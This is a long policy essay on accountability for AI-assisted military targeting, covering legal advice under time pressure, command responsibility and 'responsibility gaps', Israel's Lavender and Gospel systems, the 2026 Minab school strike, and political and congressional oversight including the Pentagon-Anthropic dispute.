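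Time is often shorter still. In a March 2026 post quoted by CSET, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the United States carried out precision strikes in the Iran campaign at a faster pace than ever before in its modern history. It warns that when people and machines work together at different speeds, the technology may drive the decisions. A lawyer with half a minute for the warehouse could perhaps ask one of the seven questions. It would be better for her to ask about the threshold a week earlier, because the answer would apply to every building on the list.

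A military lawyer also has to feel able to object. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the armed services' top uniformed lawyers, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Federal law still bars Defense Department officials from interfering with military lawyers' independent advice to commanders, so a captain advising a brigade has the same formal protection as before. But after seeing those removals, she may soften an objection or keep it to herself.

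People who support the removals can argue that elected leaders are entitled to senior advisers they trust, and that lawyers had become too cautious. That argument is about who should hold the top posts, and it leaves unclear how firmly a captain may still object. The effect on legal advice is hard to measure, since advice about strikes is usually secret and a lawyer who stays silent leaves no record of it. Her silence matters more when targeting is automated, because an objection to a threshold of 80 could remove half of a long list from consideration, rather than the one building affected by an objection to a single strike.

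### Fighting without a lawyer

Some Army lawyers expect that commanders won't be able to reach them in a large war. In *Empowering Army Leaders*, a 2026 article for the Army's field artillery journal, Matthew Smith argues that commanders must learn to act lawfully without lawyers. Command posts that transmit are easier for an enemy to find and destroy, so Smith wants to remove the lawyer from the link between the sensor that finds a target and the unit that fires at it. That would mean one fewer radio transmission. At the Army's National Training Center, brigade lawyers are already rarely in the tactical command posts that run much of the fighting.

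Smith also wants officers to unlearn habits from Iraq and Afghanistan. He quotes three officers who wrote that today's senior leaders developed under rules of engagement that specified in great detail when a commander had to approve force that might affect civilians. The three expect a war against an equally strong enemy to require more permissive rules. One of them, Lieutenant General Joseph Berger, was the Army's top lawyer until the removals of February 2025, so at least one of the lawyers removed had been arguing for fewer restrictions on commanders.

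There is a good case for part of this. Many rules in those wars were policies that went further than the law required, so an army can relax them without breaking the law. What is feasible also changes with the circumstances. A battalion that can watch three diggers for an hour in a quiet valley may lose soldiers if it watches a rocket launcher for ten minutes. Smith accepts that his approach is in tension with the requirement that legal advice be reasonably accessible. He wants to keep the lawyers' role but move more of it into teaching, with practical exercises for officers of every rank, dedicated training teams and more lawyers to staff them.

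But the old habit of waiting for permission protected civilians. An officer who had to call a senior commander before hitting a house had a reason to find out who was inside, and some time to do it. In DiMeglio's example, the irrigation ditches come up because the battalion commander telephones someone who knows about them. Large wars are also fought in towns, and the duty to take feasible precautions applies there too. Officers may need to stop waiting for permission, but they will still need to ask who lives near a target.

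Targeting software makes Smith's plan riskier. He names AI among the developments that make future battles legally difficult, yet the training he proposes covers the law, not how such tools fail. An officer can know the rules on distinction and still believe a wrong label from the software. If the software stays in use without the lawyer on the link, the officer loses the person most likely to ask when somebody last changed the software's threshold.

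The lawyer could do some of this work before the fighting starts, by agreeing conditions with the commander and writing them into the brigade's orders. For buildings near homes, for example, the orders might require an image less than two days old and a second source that the software had not used, and forbid anyone to lower the threshold without the commander's consent. A lieutenant could apply these rules without radio contact. They would have delayed tonight's strike on the warehouse until someone had watched the loading door. But rules can't cover everything. If a target meets all the conditions and still looks wrong, the officer on the spot will have to decide without a lawyer to call.

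## Responsibility: what a commander answers for when a machine proposes the target

Suppose the brigade strikes the warehouse, and the next morning rescuers find timber inside and six people dead in the house next door. The software had labelled the building a "probable munitions store", an analyst had passed the label on, a lawyer had not objected and a colonel had given the order. The colonel may have to answer for the deaths in four ways, and people who insist that "the commander is responsible" often don't make clear which one they mean.

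The commander's criminal liability for her own order depends mainly on what she knew and intended. If she knew there were no rockets at the target and ordered the strike anyway, she committed a war crime, whatever score the software gave. If she honestly and reasonably believed the software's label, she probably did not. International courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough, which matters for an officer who approves labels without caring whether they are right.

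Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The US Supreme Court upheld a version of this rule in 1946, in the case of Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, and lawyers have argued about it ever since. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, makes civilian superiors harder to convict, because prosecutors must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

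An armed service can discipline an officer for carelessness that no court would treat as a crime, by reprimanding her or removing her from command. After an American gunship destroyed the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody, because it concluded that none of them had meant to attack a hospital.

The duty to explain applies even if nobody was at fault. A commander who learns of a possible violation has to report it, and she or a higher headquarters has to find out what happened. Software especially complicates this duty. The label helps the colonel show that she acted in good faith, but investigators may be unable to find out why the software gave the building a score of 84.

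### The claim that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. Rob Sparrow, who wants officers to practise questioning their instruments, made the best-known version of the argument about weapons in 2007. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had some control over it.
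2. Some autonomous weapons will kill people in ways that neither their makers nor their users could foresee or control.
3. The weapon cannot bear the responsibility itself, because punishing a machine achieves nothing.
4. Nobody will therefore be responsible for some of the wrongful deaths these weapons cause.
5. It is wrong to fight with weapons that cause such deaths, so states should not use them.

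The usual reply is that whoever orders the use of a weapon is responsible for what it does. A commander who releases a drone without being able to predict its targets knows that it may choose a wrong one. She imposes that risk on other people and is responsible for the result, much as a driver with bad brakes is responsible for a crash whose time and place he could not have predicted. On this view, the second premise requires too much foresight, because she needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the particular death.

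In *Command Responsibility*, Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, gives a legal version of this reply. He accepts that a weapon might do something wholly unforeseeable after its commander has taken every reasonable precaution, and that she would then not be liable. But he argues that this can happen only once. She has to report the first incident and make sure someone investigates it, and if she carries on as before, she can no longer claim to be surprised.

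Whether an error counts as new depends on how broadly investigators describe it. Suppose a drone mistakes a water tanker for a fuel lorry in May and a school bus for a troop carrier in June. The second error is new if the first was recorded as misidentifying a tanker, but a repeat if it was recorded as misidentifying a vehicle. Software also repeats errors quickly, so if 500 drones run the same model, dozens of people may die before anyone learns of the first one.

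Miller's other point is harder for believers in the gap to answer. A satellite-guided bomb can veer off because of an unexpected fault and kill civilians, and if the commander and pilot had reasonably relied on the guidance, probably nobody has broken the law. War already includes deaths for which nobody is guilty, and few people would ban guided bombs because of them. Sparrow's supporters can answer that a person at least chose where to aim the bomb. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against a drone that searches ten square kilometres for two hours, and much weaker against Maven, where a person has to approve each target. With decision-support software, the problem is almost the opposite, because there is always somebody to blame but that person may not deserve it.

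### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that folds up in a crash so that the passengers do not take the full force. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it.

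An officer may have half a minute per target and no access to the data behind each score. If whoever approves a strike answers for it, she takes the blame for a failure of the whole system as if it were her own mistake. The board in the Patriot case came close to blaming one person in this way when it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director but left in place the postings and training that produced him.

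In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt uses Elish's idea of the crumple zone to add a category to the old excuse about "bad apples". A bad apple knows the rules and breaks them, and a mad apple has lost the ability to judge. Devitt calls the officer in the crumple zone a "cooked apple". This officer is sane and well-meaning, but her role in the system has shrunk so much that she can no longer understand or change the situation. Devitt doesn't think the officer is responsible for the decision.

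That conclusion is right for some officers but would be a convenient excuse for others. An officer who had ten minutes and a second drone overhead, and used neither to check the target, is not in a crumple zone. Whether an officer is in one depends on what she could have checked with the time and access she had. If she could have checked almost nothing, the next person to question is whoever decided how much time and access she would get.

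The public may be more forgiving of operators than Elish's idea suggests. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. They varied the division of work between machine and person, and measured how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. Their measure of "interpersonal trust" also fell, while trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

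This is evidence that the public does not generally want to punish whoever sat nearest to the machine. But less blame for the operator does not necessarily mean more for the commander, the company or the minister. The researchers also told survey participants how autonomous the system was, whereas after a real strike the public hears from a ministry, which may insist that a human made the decision. Officers on a disciplinary board may judge differently from both the survey participants and the public.

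Some campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons rely on the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that protects people under "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies. Zwald and colleagues see their results as relevant to whether the clause can support a ban. If Americans trust an autonomous system's reliability about as much as a human-run one's, it is harder to claim that the public conscience has already rejected autonomous weapons, though people can think a weapon reliable and still object to it.

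### Moving the duty to those who build and buy

One alternative to blaming the officer at the screen is to hold people responsible earlier, while the weapon can still be tested. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army officer, proposes this in *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), where he compares weapons with soldiers. Corn argues that every soldier is already an autonomous weapon system, because he carries a rifle and decides for himself when to fire it. No army can guarantee that he will obey the law, but it sends him to war because training, discipline and supervision give it enough confidence that he will.

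Basic training provides only part of a commander's confidence that a soldier will act lawfully. The soldier's unit commander drills him further, punishes small offences before they become large ones, and shows by example what the unit will tolerate. An autonomous weapon arrives finished, so the commander who receives it is like one who has to send a replacement into battle the day he arrives from basic training. Unlike the weapon, though, the replacement would start to pick up the unit's standards within hours. Corn concludes that assurance of lawful conduct has to come mainly from development and testing, because the commander in the field can add so little.

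He sets three requirements. The command that wants the weapon must define its "task and purpose", for example finding and suppressing air defences, so that lawyers know what they are reviewing it for. The state must set standards of legal compliance and field only weapons that meet them. Specialist lawyers who understand the software must then judge its risk of error in the stated task.

Restricting a weapon to a narrow task can make up for much of the judgement it lacks. Neither an anti-personnel mine nor the Phalanx gun can tell a fighter from a civilian, but many states have banned the mine and hardly anyone objects to the gun. Corn argues that this is because anyone can step on a mine, while Phalanx fires at fast, low-flying missiles near a warship at sea, where almost nothing else would set it off.

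Corn wants a higher standard for machines than for soldiers, because experts can examine software beforehand, while the flaw that leads a soldier to murder civilians may stay hidden until he does it. The commander also cannot correct the weapon's judgement once she has the weapon. Corn's confidence that experts can "debug" a weapon's AI more thoroughly than anyone can vet a person looks optimistic for models that learn from data. Nobody can read through such a model line by line, and even 300 trials without an error do not rule out a 1 per cent error rate.

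Corn would back the requirements with what he calls procurement responsibility, which extends command responsibility to the officials who approve a weapon. The approving official would be criminally responsible if the weapon violated the law of war and its testing and review had been objectively inadequate. Corn hopes this would make senior people cautious and stop them from leaving the real decision to technicians and lawyers. He admits that existing doctrine cannot support this extension, because a procurement official rarely commands anyone.

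The proposal puts responsibility on people who had months to decide and could demand test results, which is fairer than putting it on a captain who had half a minute. In the United States, the senior officials who approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 could be held responsible. But they approve a weapon for stated conditions, and a brigade may later use it in others. The official could then blame the brigade for ignoring the conditions, and the brigade could blame the official for describing them badly. Stand-alone targeting software may not go through the senior review, so there might be no official to hold to account.

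### Command as the measure of control

Miller leaves responsibility with commanders and asks what they would need for that to be fair. Commanders today control an operation through orders about where their troops may go, when, and what they may not hit, but they do not control each pull of a trigger. Miller therefore defines meaningful human control as the control commanders need to meet their responsibilities for their forces. A weapon's design must let them understand what it can and cannot do and explain this to their troops. They must be able to limit at least when and where it operates. If it does something unexpected, investigators must be able to find out why.

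How much more control a commander needs depends on the weapon and the setting. Miller analyzes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that hunts tanks along a road.

| Situation | Control the commander needs |
|---|---|
| The weapon misidentifies far fewer vehicles than people do | Minimal; using it might even count as a precaution |
| It does slightly worse than people, on open road | Limits to stretches far from towns and hours with little traffic, perhaps with roadblocks |
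| It works closer to a town | Also no-fire areas around hospitals, religious buildings and crowded districts |
| It cannot tell tanks from civilian vehicles in streets | A person who approves or supervises each attack |
| The enemy may jam the supervisor's link | An instruction set beforehand to stop or carry on if the link fails |

If the weapon can't store such an instruction, Miller would have the commander plan as if nobody were supervising it. The table is more useful to a brigade than an argument about whether a human is "in the loop", because it connects the amount of supervision to an error rate and a place. It also shows why Miller needs honest testing, since every row begins with a fact about the weapon that the commander has to get from somebody else.

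He divides liability when a commander has been given bad information. If a higher headquarters gave her an inaccurate account of the weapon's reliability, the higher commander may face discipline for failing to prepare her. If she should have known the account was wrong, perhaps because the weapon had malfunctioned the week before, she may be liable too. This answers much of Elish's worry, since nobody is liable for what she could not reasonably have discovered.

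The weak point in Miller's model is that it extends command responsibility from people to machines. Under that doctrine, commanders are criminally liable for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes. A drone cannot commit a crime, so if it kills the wrong people and no person intended that, there may be no crime for which the commander could be responsible. Miller writes that a commander may be criminally liable for failing to prevent the weapon's inappropriate use of force, but he does not show how a court would resolve this problem. His model works as a standard for designing weapons and disciplining officers, but to imprison a commander under it, prosecutors would probably need either a new law or a human subordinate who had used the weapon criminally.

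If armed forces strictly applied Miller's condition that investigators can explain the weapon's behaviour, they might also have to give up some of their most capable models, which may be more than he expected. He concedes that without "understandable AI" commanders would have to restrict a weapon sharply after an unexplained incident or stop using it. And the explanations that software gives for its own output can be wrong, as Nathan Wood warned about handlers.

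Miller is answering Rebecca Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts*. Crootof would rather make states pay for the harm their autonomous weapons do, whether or not anyone is guilty. The family next door to the warehouse could then be compensated without anyone having to prove what the colonel knew, but they would not learn from this why the missile was fired.

### Rehearsing decisions in advance

Miller's commander sets limits before an attack, but she may not know which limits matter until she has seen the weapon go wrong. Devitt proposes that she find out in simulation, then record what an autonomous system may do when she is unable to intervene. This "advance control directive" is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would accept if she became too ill to decide.

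Devitt is writing about systems that work at a pace people cannot follow. A cyber defence may act before anyone has read the alert, a swarm may make hundreds of decisions at once, and an underwater drone may take weeks to cross an ocean, during which its supervisor stops paying attention. In a simulator, staff can slow down the cyber defence, present the swarm's decisions one by one, or compress the drone's voyage into an afternoon, so that the commander can think through each choice at human speed.

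Before using the drone that searches ten square kilometres for rocket launchers, the commander might simulate the search many times with a lawyer, engineers, simulation specialists and people who have fought in similar terrain. They would vary the weather, traffic and enemy tricks. Devitt describes an experimental tool that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages in a war game, so they could also see what the drone does with bad information. If the simulated drone attacks a lorry loaded with pipes, the commander would decide whether to forbid attacks near the builders' yard, require a second sensor reading, or not use the drone.

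She then signs a directive. Devitt would have it cover the drone's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions she authorises, her goals and tolerance for risk, the legal rules that apply, and who answers for which function. It would also cover safety procedures, recovery of a damaged drone and the records the drone must keep. The higher commander would have to understand a summary and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. Devitt wants a named person to bear that responsibility. A legislative proposal for self-driving cars in Australia would instead make the software company liable for crashes while the automated system is driving.

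A directive would do little to make a commander responsible if she signed it without the relevant facts. In medicine, misleading information can undermine a patient's consent, and Devitt applies the same rule to commanders. If officials showed her only the successful test runs, she did not freely accept the risk and can't be fully responsible for it. A commander therefore has a reason to ask about the failed runs, and if nobody showed them to her, investigators can look at the officials who briefed her.

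Devitt acknowledges that her medical model has a poor record. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but she cites extensive evidence that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course people discussed. War is at least as unpredictable. She hopes machines will be easier to plan for, since they do not change their minds and commanders can restrict them to a few functions.

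The comparison is also weaker because a patient accepts risks to her own body, while the commander accepts them on behalf of people who live near the target and have not agreed to anything. A rehearsal is also only as good as the simulator, and a commander who has watched a hundred simulated attacks in which nothing goes wrong may become overconfident. The main benefit may come from the failures she sees before she signs, more than from the document. No armed force appears to have tested Devitt's proposal against ordinary planning.

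### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza shows how much who answers for a strike depends on disputed facts. The Israeli military has used a program called Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets, while another, Lavender, concerned people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a targeting "machine", which most commentators take to be Gospel, had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year. He said Israel attacked about half of the machine's targets, so people or other systems were holding back many proposals, but he did not explain how they chose.

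Outsiders still cannot tell whether officers approved the names Lavender produced in about 20 seconds each, as critics allege, or used it only as a database, as the military maintains. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of such haste. Hehir (2026), in the campaigning article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, treats approvals within seconds in Gaza as established fact. *+972 Magazine* also reported in April 2024 that the military had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct and then authorised the system's wide use.

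If the *+972* account is correct, there is no responsibility gap. Somebody knew that about one name in ten was wrong and decided to accept that. The officer with 20 seconds was in Elish's crumple zone, and those most responsible were the people who accepted the error rate and arranged the work so that nobody would catch the errors. Lawyers would still disagree about whether that decision was a crime. If the military's account is correct, responsibility works in the ordinary way. An analyst answers for the evidence on each person, and a commander answers for the attack.

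Later reporting focused more on the orders than on the software. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, including on targets that had not been a priority before. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law. People wrote this rule, and a rule like it can cause many deaths even if every target is correctly identified.

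Hehir notes that a strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful if the target is important enough. If a force carries out a thousand such strikes in a day, thousands of civilians may die without any officer having approved an unlawful attack. The law of proportionality applies to each attack separately, so the commander of one such strike has nothing to answer for in court. Whoever set the pace of strikes and the permitted number of deaths determined the total, and may have to account for it politically even if no prosecutor can bring a case.

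### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iran says three missiles hit the school and 168 people died, according to Tehran Times' *Iran to pursue legal case over US strike on Minab school*.

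Most of what the public has learned about the cause comes from one Bloomberg investigation, based on unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Newspapers around the world have repeated its account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Question | Well supported | Dependent on unnamed officials, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Whose missiles? | Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have | Whether two or three hit |
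| What could planners have seen? | Satellite images showed walls around the school by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018 | An analyst recorded changes in 2019, in a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| What did Maven do? | American staff used it in the campaign | Some staff expected it to flag old intelligence; whether it proposed the school |
| How careful were the checks? | US forces reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Work on target lists shrank from hours to minutes; no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site |
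| What has the inquiry found? | The Pentagon had published no findings by mid-October | Officials describe a series of preventable lapses |

The dates in the second row come from Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The school building had once been part of a military compound, and the main database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautions that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack it.

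It is also unclear whether software put the school on the target list. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, which had probably been on American target lists for years. If so, the original error was human and predated the software. Maven would then have passed the error quickly to people who believed that a person or a system had already checked the target.

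Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that other people are responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Both statements can be true, because staff may have trusted Maven to do a job that Palantir had never taken on. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* the tools have already found some anomalies. The check was technically possible, but before February nobody had made sure it was done.

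Each of the three proposals would have caught a different part of this. Corn's helps least, because testing the software would not have corrected a database that was wrong about the school, though a procurement official might have foreseen that busy staff would expect too much of Maven. Miller's commander has a duty to seek out reasonably available information, and she could easily ask Maven's maker whether the software flags old intelligence. Her superiors would have to answer for how much time she had, since officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the final checks.

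Devitt's rehearsal looks the most useful, even though she designed it for autonomous systems. If staff had included a few long-closed bases in an exercise to test whether Maven flagged them, they would have learned that it did not. A commander could then have recorded a limit, such as no strike on a building until someone had checked a recent image and confirmed what the building was used for. This is hindsight, and exercise planners would have had to think of that particular failure. But outdated intelligence is an old problem, and it had already contributed to the Belgrade embassy bombing.

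The legal position is less clear. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights". The finding is not binding and rests on a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have to prove what a particular person knew or intended. If the officials' account is right, one person failed to connect two systems, another did not update a record, and others hurried the checks or cut the staff who look for civilians. They could have done all this without intending to harm a child. Their failures were foreseeable, so this is not the gap that Matthias and Sparrow described, but the blame may be divided among so many people that no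 criminal case succeeds. Discipline can deal with this better, because a service can reprimand several people for separate lapses.

The cuts had removed one of the few groups whose job was to look for civilian sites such as playgrounds. Civilian-harm teams map who lives and works near possible targets and suggest ways to attack that put those people at less risk. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the civilian-harm programme in May 2026, but a review of the whole programme cannot replace findings on this strike.

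Those findings have been slow to appear. The administration first tried to blame Iranian forces, although some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the missiles were American. An inquiry opened in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October, sources told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that senior officials meant to hold the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and The Straits Times notes that officials had made no final decision on timing. Iran says it will sue in several countries' courts.

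### Whether anyone can tell afterwards

In the Minab case, investigators apparently worked out a good deal about how staff had used Maven, but that may not always be possible. Hehir writes that when people asked the Pentagon whether AI had contributed to strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said this was impossible to determine. She gives no technical reason. Staff may not have recorded which targets came from software, or how much the software's output influenced their decisions.

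Either would defeat the duty to explain. If the military cannot tell whether a program contributed to a death, it cannot tell whether the program caused others, and a commander cannot apply Miller's rule that he or she must learn from the first incident. Nor can an officer who followed the software in good faith prove that she did, which makes it easier to blame her even if she was careful. Poor records also make it easier to excuse an officer who was careless.

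A useful record would include the software version, the score and threshold, the age of each piece of evidence on the screen, and any dismissed warnings. It would also show who approved the target, how long the file was open, and how many other proposals that person approved and rejected in the same shift. Devitt wants autonomous systems to record their internal processes and surroundings for the same purpose, and Australia's system of control requires an auditable trail of decisions.

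Most of this costs little to store, but staff have to start recording before the strike, and a log can mislead. If it shows that an officer spent twenty seconds on the final screen, that looks damning if she knew nothing else about the target, but much less so if she had spent the previous two days watching the building.

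## Political authorisation: what ministers and legislators approve and can check

Political authorisation is the permission that elected leaders and their appointees give, usually in advance, for other people to use force within limits. A defence minister will probably never see the file on the brigade's warehouse, but by the time a colonel decides whether to strike it, the minister has already approved the rules of engagement, the money for the targeting software and perhaps a limit on how many civilians a strike may be expected to kill.

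Politicians occasionally approve individual strikes. In August 2015 Britain's defence secretary, Michael Fallon, authorised the drone attack that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from their defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They reportedly proposed more than 50, and he approved them all. His approvals don't show whether the rule restrained commanders, who may have dropped strikes they expected him to refuse.

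| What politicians approve | Example | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | What is appropriate for a given weapon |
| A delegation of authority | A brigade commander may approve strikes on munitions stores | How strong the evidence must be |
| A budget | Money for the Maven Smart System | Its settings, and how staff use it |
| A limit on civilian harm | Strikes expected to kill more than five civilians go to a higher headquarters | How many smaller strikes take place, and whether the estimates are right |
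| A single strike | The attack on Khan | Whether the briefing is accurate |

A minister can authorise a system without overseeing or understanding it. Overseeing it means finding out how people use the permission and being able to change or withdraw it. Understanding it means knowing enough about the system to foresee what the permission will lead to. Suppose a minister approves a limit of five civilian deaths per strike when her forces strike 20 targets a day. They could then kill up to 100 civilians a day, by their own estimates, without asking a higher headquarters. If new software raises the number of strikes to 500 a day, the same limit allows up to 2,500 deaths a day, and nobody has to seek her approval again.

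Political oversight can fail even when no AI is involved. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. Later that month the Dutch defence minister told parliament she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes. The public learned of the Dutch role from journalists in 2019, and an official inquiry later criticised how heavily the Netherlands had relied on American information. The minister had authorised the mission, but her account to parliament depended on what other people had found out and told her.

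### Britain's undefined promise

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. It concluded that the government had not lived up to its description of its own approach as "ambitious, safe, responsible". It asked ministers to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon system, ensure human control throughout such a weapon's life, and give Parliament enough time and information to examine the policy. It accepted that some of this information would be secret, but argued that ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability.

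In its February 2024 reply, the British government said caution was already its policy and declined to adopt the definition. It had long said that it had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop any, and would keep people involved to a degree that suited the context.

The government had reasons to avoid a definition, since technology could soon make it obsolete and diplomats might lose room to negotiate an international one. But Parliament can't check a promise not to build fully autonomous weapons unless it knows which weapons count. The drone that searches ten square kilometres for rocket launchers might count because it chooses its own targets, or might not because a commander chose the area and the type of target. Without a definition, a minister could truthfully give Parliament the same assurance before and after buying it.

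Later policy has dealt more with how the Ministry of Defence manages AI than with what Parliament can see. JSP 936 set out detailed duties for officials in November 2024. In June 2025, the government's Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Most of this web would be decision support, so a definition of autonomous weapons would do little to help Parliament examine it.

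British targeting doctrine leaves room for a political judgement. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. In the article's example, intelligence staff have found a senior enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful, and he is about to leave, but he is also in secret ceasefire talks that his death would probably end. Neither a lawyer's approval nor a perfect identification of the man would settle whether to strike.

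### The American assurance that humans decide

Hegseth signed a strategy in January 2026 to make the American military an "AI-first" force. He ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. An elected government is entitled to make that political choice about risk, but he made it for the whole department, even though mislabelling a school as a military target has far more serious consequences than summarising a supply contract badly.

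In spring 2026 Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He added that AI was not making lethal decisions. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the process. Commanders can therefore follow the law while leaving much of the work to software.

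A Pentagon official also told Lyngaas that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. The official may have been describing current practice, or using "in the loop" to mean that a person activated the weapon. A senator who heard the phrase could reasonably think someone approves every shot.

General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said that his staff had built a system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. He credits AI with presenting huge amounts of data to commanders more coherently. Kurilla's account and Hegseth's can both be true, because a person may approve every target while the software determines which targets she sees.

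### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, wanted to keep its ban on the Pentagon using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in late February 2026, Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic sued. By May, Hegseth had called the company's chief executive an "ideological lunatic", and Lyngaas found the two sides still in a legal battle.

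The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting each supplier set its own limits on military use. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during a war because the company dislikes the operation. Forces might also have to follow several private policies in addition to the law.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. A manufacturer may know more about such weaknesses than its customer, and other suppliers also restrict what their products are certified to do. Because existing law does not ban autonomous weapons as such, "any lawful use" could include them. Congress could settle the matter by passing its own limits, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from and would be set by legislators whom voters can remove.

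The best-known public dispute about military AI was mostly about fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon said it was not pursuing. The dispute also left out much of what the military was already doing. Lyngaas's sources say that Claude was used for decision support in the war in Iran, where it helped to sift intelligence and flag possible targets. A person could still approve those targets, so this use did not obviously break either of Anthropic's limits.

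### What Congress can find out

Congress can authorise spending, refuse it or attach conditions to it. At a House hearing in April 2026 on a proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget, Hegseth announced a new command dedicated to autonomous warfare, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Members who vote for such a budget help authorise the command, even if they never vote on how much its weapons may do without human involvement.

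Existing US law gives legislators some information. The Pentagon has to notify the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and a revision is overdue. It also has to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons that officials have approved, rejected or exempted from review. A separate annual report covers civilians killed in American operations.

These duties do not fully cover software that only proposes targets. Maven, for example, does not belong on a list of autonomous weapons, and a count of dead civilians does not show whether a program proposed the targets. Judging by the answer Hehir reports about the 2024 strikes in Iraq, the Pentagon may not be able to supply that information. Congress can demand a figure, but the Pentagon may have none to send if nobody recorded it at the time.

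Members of Congress have tried to fill the gap with letters. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth about AI's role in the war with Iran and in the attack on the school in Minab. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, they asked whether AI's output was "subject to human review and at what point". The timing matters because a review before the software filters the evidence is very different from a click at the end. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote again in September, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. A minority party usually needs the majority's help to force an answer to such questions.

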